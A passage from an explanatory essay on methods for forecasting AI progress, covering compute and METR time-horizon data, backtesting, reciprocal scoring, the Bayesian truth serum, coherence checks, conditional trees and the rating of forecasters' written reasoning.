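| Public data on the system | Open-weight systems | Closed systems |
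|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 35 | 1 |
| METR time horizon only | 0 | 19 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon at 50% success. None of them is open-weight, and none of the closed systems released in 2026 has a compute estimate.

With so few systems, the slope is uncertain even when the line fits well. Suppose a straight line through the seven points, on logarithmic axes, explains 90% of the variation in time horizons. The 95% confidence interval for its slope would still extend about 38% above and below the estimate, compared with about 9% if all 62 systems had both measurements. If the central slope implied that a target horizon needed six orders of magnitude more compute, the interval would imply anywhere from 4.3 to 9.7. If compute grew fivefold a year, reaching the target would take between 6 and 14 years.

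That interval assumes the seven systems are a random sample, which they aren't. Costa argues that whether a system has a compute figure depends on its developer's practices, its release date and whether it is open. The fitted line therefore describes an older group of closed models and may not apply to current ones. Compute, training methods and data all improved over the same years, so seven points can't separate their effects.

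Some public compute figures are also estimated from test scores. If any of the seven were, the line would partly relate test performance to itself. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of models within a family avoids some of these problems.

Costa also compared METR's old and new measurements for seven systems that had both. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). This difference alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which is most of the drop to the 131 days METR reported for the period since 2023. A forecaster who combined old and new measurements without adjusting them could mistake a change in the test for faster AI progress.

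METR also supplied 52 of the 71 numerical results in the audit. Costa warns against treating those as 52 independent confirmations, because they share tasks and methods. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the 62 systems for an analysis he had planned, so the percentages don't describe all AI systems. The shortage of systems with both measurements is still a problem for anyone using the same public data.

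### Agreement between methods

Forecasters can check an estimate against one made by a method that relies on different inputs. For example, Epoch AI's estimates from hardware and from operation counts were within a factor of 1.7 of each other.

How much comfort to take from agreement depends on whether the errors are independent. If each estimate has a standard deviation of s on a log scale and their errors have correlation ρ:

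standard deviation of the gap between them = s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

standard deviation of the error in their average = s × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

The table shows both as factors when each estimate alone is typically off by a factor of 2.

| Correlation between errors | Typical gap between estimates | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Estimates with strongly correlated errors agree more closely, but their average is less accurate. Close agreement is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if the estimator has reason to think the errors are independent.

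The hardware and operation counts use mostly different inputs, but they can share errors. If a developer trained a model in two stages and described only the first, both estimates would leave out the second. An estimator who has finished one calculation may also fill in a missing input in the other with a value that makes the results agree. It helps to have two people work separately and write down their assumptions before comparing results.

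Dividing the estimated operation count by the estimated number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed gives the implied utilisation. If the count is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the chips could have done 5 × 10²⁵, utilisation was 40%, which is normal. If the chips could have done only 1.5 × 10²⁵, utilisation would have been 133%, so at least one estimate must be wrong. This check can't detect an error that changes both numbers by the same factor.

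### Backtesting

In a backtest, the forecaster runs a model using only the information available at some earlier date, then compares its forecasts with what happened. In 2024, for example, Epoch AI recommended assuming that the compute of the largest training runs would grow four- to fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, that growth rate gives 5.3 to 9.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.8.

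That is a good result, but Epoch AI supplied both the trend and the Grok 4 estimate used to grade it, and that estimate is uncertain. The result also depends on which model is being forecast. The same trend would have been at least five times too high for GPT-5, estimated at about 10²⁶ FLOP in Ho's comparison.

The main danger in backtesting is tuning the model until it fits results the forecaster already knows. If someone tries 20 unrelated versions of a model and each has a 5% chance of matching the past by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will match. Forecasters can guard against this in several ways:

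- They can fix the model and the scoring rule before looking at the later data.
- They can use the data as published at the time, without later corrections.
- They can repeat the test from several starting dates and report every result.
- They can say how many versions they tried.

Costa recommends a frozen procedure of this kind and wants forecasters to check how often outcomes fall inside their stated ranges, even after a benchmark changes. Testing language models requires an extra precaution because their training data may include the outcome. In one test, Karvetski and colleagues addressed this by using questions that resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended.

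Even a clean backtest can test only mechanisms that were already operating. Much of the fast progress in Davidson's model comes from AI doing AI research, which hardly happened before 2023. A version without that feedback might match the past just as well and forecast a much later date. Repeated tests also aren't independent if they all use the same few years of data.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

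*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters when the answer is unknown. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

For example, a forecaster estimating GPT-5's training compute might receive a bonus of $100 × (1 − d²), where d is the distance in orders of magnitude between their estimate and the other group's median. Suppose that median is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

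| Forecaster | Forecast (FLOP) | Distance (orders of magnitude) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 × 10²⁵ | 0.30 | $91 |
| Ben | 1 × 10²⁶ | 0.10 | $99 |
| Carla | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.57 | $67 |

If the other group has studied the same evidence carefully, your best guess at their answer should be your best guess at the truth. But if GPT-5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Carla would earn the least despite being exactly right.

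Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online, of whom 1,284 passed the checks. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, giving a median and four other points in their range. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group competed to come closest to the actual outcomes, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third had its winners chosen by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

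The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the lottery group's average. More negative numbers are better.

| Group | Error of median forecasts | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters made median forecasts as accurate as those of people scored on outcomes, but they were slightly less accurate across the whole range (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the lottery group.

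Lehmann points out that this experiment differed somewhat from the method described above, in which each group predicts the other. Its participants predicted a panel that they knew was more skilled than they were. The superforecasters were also scored on real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate. With an AGI date, neither group would have an outcome to be scored on. The experiment also covered forecasts less than a month ahead.

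In a second study in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies very similarly by lives saved in 2020 (a rank correlation of 0.83). Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that the government didn't adopt, but the forecasters also predicted deaths without any sudden change in policy, and those forecasts can be checked. They were much too low, even though the teams had agreed closely. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For all of 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 had died by late September.

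Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. Forecasters might all settle on a lazy answer, which scores well if everybody does the same. Organisers can counter this by including people known to work hard, so that a lazy answer is likely to score badly. Friends on opposite teams could also coordinate their answers, which organisers can discourage by keeping the teams anonymous. In a survey after the second study, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

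The hardest failure to prevent is that a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That works for a fact in an obscure article. But if each person had a 0.1% chance of learning GPT-5's real compute, a team of 50 would miss it 95% of the time, and a forecaster who did know it would be better off keeping quiet.

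The 2022 tournament also measured how well people predicted others' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did it worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate, because people often assume that others agree with them. If most participants thought extinction unlikely, those who shared that view would have predicted the group well whether or not it was correct.

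Predicting a group's answers can also be hard. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public gave a median 30% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, but their typical guess of the public's median was 40%. Their typical guess of the public's median year for the chance to reach 50% was 2050, which matched the actual median.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using the same approach for other things that have no answer, such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a question would reveal.

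### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had earlier tackled the problem that rewarding agreement encourages people to hide unusual views. His method asks everyone for their own answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In simplified form:

score for an answer = log₁₀(share who gave it ÷ share predicted to give it)

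Respondents also earn points for accurately predicting how others will answer. Suppose 100 people say whether GPT-5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and everyone predicts that 25% will say yes. If 40% actually say yes, each person who said yes scores log₁₀(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.20, and each person who said no scores log₁₀(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.10. The minority scores higher because it is larger than people predicted. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the majority, since the median answer is no.

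People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it. Someone who believes the answer is yes will therefore expect others to underestimate how many people agree, and will expect a good score for saying yes. The proof that honest answers get the highest expected score requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, and it applies only to questions with a fixed set of answers.

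The evidence for the method is thin. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that researchers can't yet recommend using them. Most experiments on the truth serum never explained it to participants, but only told them that honest answers would earn more. That message does seem to work. In one experiment, people gave 44% of their earnings to charity, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Hypothetical answers fell to 47% when the researchers added the message about honesty.

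That is evidence of honesty, but an honest forecaster can still be wrong. When researchers used the same message for predictions of American football games, even people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts. Methods that compare people's answers can also be gamed. In a 2014 experiment on a related method, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. The game was very simple and repeated many times, which made coordinating easier than it would be in a forecasting tournament.

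Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum share a basic weakness because they compare people's answers only with other people's answers. If everyone relies on the same published estimate for GPT-5 and that estimate is a third of the true value, reciprocal scoring will reward them for repeating it. The truth serum can also reward a false belief if it is more common than people expected.

### Coherence checks

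A set of forecasts can be checked for contradictions even when the answers are unknown. The chance of AGI by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. The chance that two things both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. An organiser can ask forecasters for these probabilities separately, mixed in with other questions, and measure how inconsistent they are.

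The superforecasters' median answers on explosive economic growth failed the first of these tests in 2022. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, the second median could not have been lower than the first. So either some individuals contradicted themselves or different people answered the two questions.

Researchers have included a coherence task among their tests for good forecasters, for example in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024). But a person's forecasts can be consistent with one another even if the person knows nothing about the subject. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 2% by 2040 and 3% by 2050 is coherent, and so is someone who says 90%, 95% and 99% for the same dates. A coherence check can show that at least one number in a set is wrong, but not which one.

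### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to find early questions that bear on a distant one. Forecasters suggest events that could happen soon, estimate how likely each event is, and say what they would think about the distant question if that event did or didn't happen. Each event is a branching point, and further events can branch from it.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 and is choosing between two questions that resolve at the end of 2027. These numbers are invented.

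| Question for the end of 2027 | Chance of yes | AGI by 2040 if yes | AGI by 2040 if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI automate half of AI research tasks? | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Has any training run passed 10²⁷ FLOP? | 90% | 41% | 31% |

One way to measure a question's value is by how much its answer is expected to improve the forecaster's Brier score on the distant question. This equals the average squared change in the forecast. For the research question it is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1², or 0.04. For the compute question it is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09², or 0.0009. The research question is about 44 times as informative, mainly because the forecaster already expects the compute milestone to happen.

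Forecasters can also check the tree for coherence, because the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the original 40%. Two people who disagree about AGI can look for an early question on which they expect different answers, and whoever was wrong will have to explain the result.

A tree measures how much the answer to a question would change the forecaster's mind, which may differ from how much it should. Only one branch happens, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will automate half of research tasks could still be wrong that this makes AGI by 2040 likely. Forecasters may also fail to change their minds as they said they would, so recording their conditional forecasts in advance is worthwhile.

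### Judging the written reasoning

The remaining option is to read the forecaster's explanation. Karvetski and colleagues found that patterns of reasoning scored by a language model were related to accuracy. They also tested human judgment. In the final season of the tournament they studied, forecasters rated the usefulness of others' explanations from 1 to 5 without seeing the probabilities. The comparison covers 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each.

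The average human rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with a forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language-model scores. Its correlation with the square root of the explanation's word count was 0.62, although forecasts with longer explanations were no more accurate. Raters also gave more credit for facts than the link between facts and accuracy justified. They hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast once the researchers held the other patterns constant. Raters often disagreed with one another.

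A long, factual and overconfident explanation can therefore earn a high rating for a bad forecast. Among the third of explanations that people rated highest, higher-rated ones were no more accurate than lower-rated ones. Paying forecasters according to such ratings would give them a reason to write more and sound surer. This matters particularly for AGI forecasts, because no outcome will soon show whether a persuasive writer was right.

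Human raters did better in a second study, where they rated the helpfulness of 42,809 explanations. Their ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.16 for the language model. The language model was still better at identifying accurate forecasters from at least ten explanations each (0.46 compared with 0.33).

Both kinds of rating were better at spotting poor forecasts than at picking out the best ones, so they are more useful for deciding which forecasts to ignore than for choosing between two well-argued AGI dates. Karvetski and colleagues fitted their scores to questions that had resolved, so it is unknown whether the scores work for events decades away. A forecaster who knew the list of patterns could also write an explanation to match it, or have a language model do so.

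Readers can also check a forecast for errors before its outcome is known. titotal, for example, found the error in the *AI 2027* graph by comparing it with the forecasters' code.
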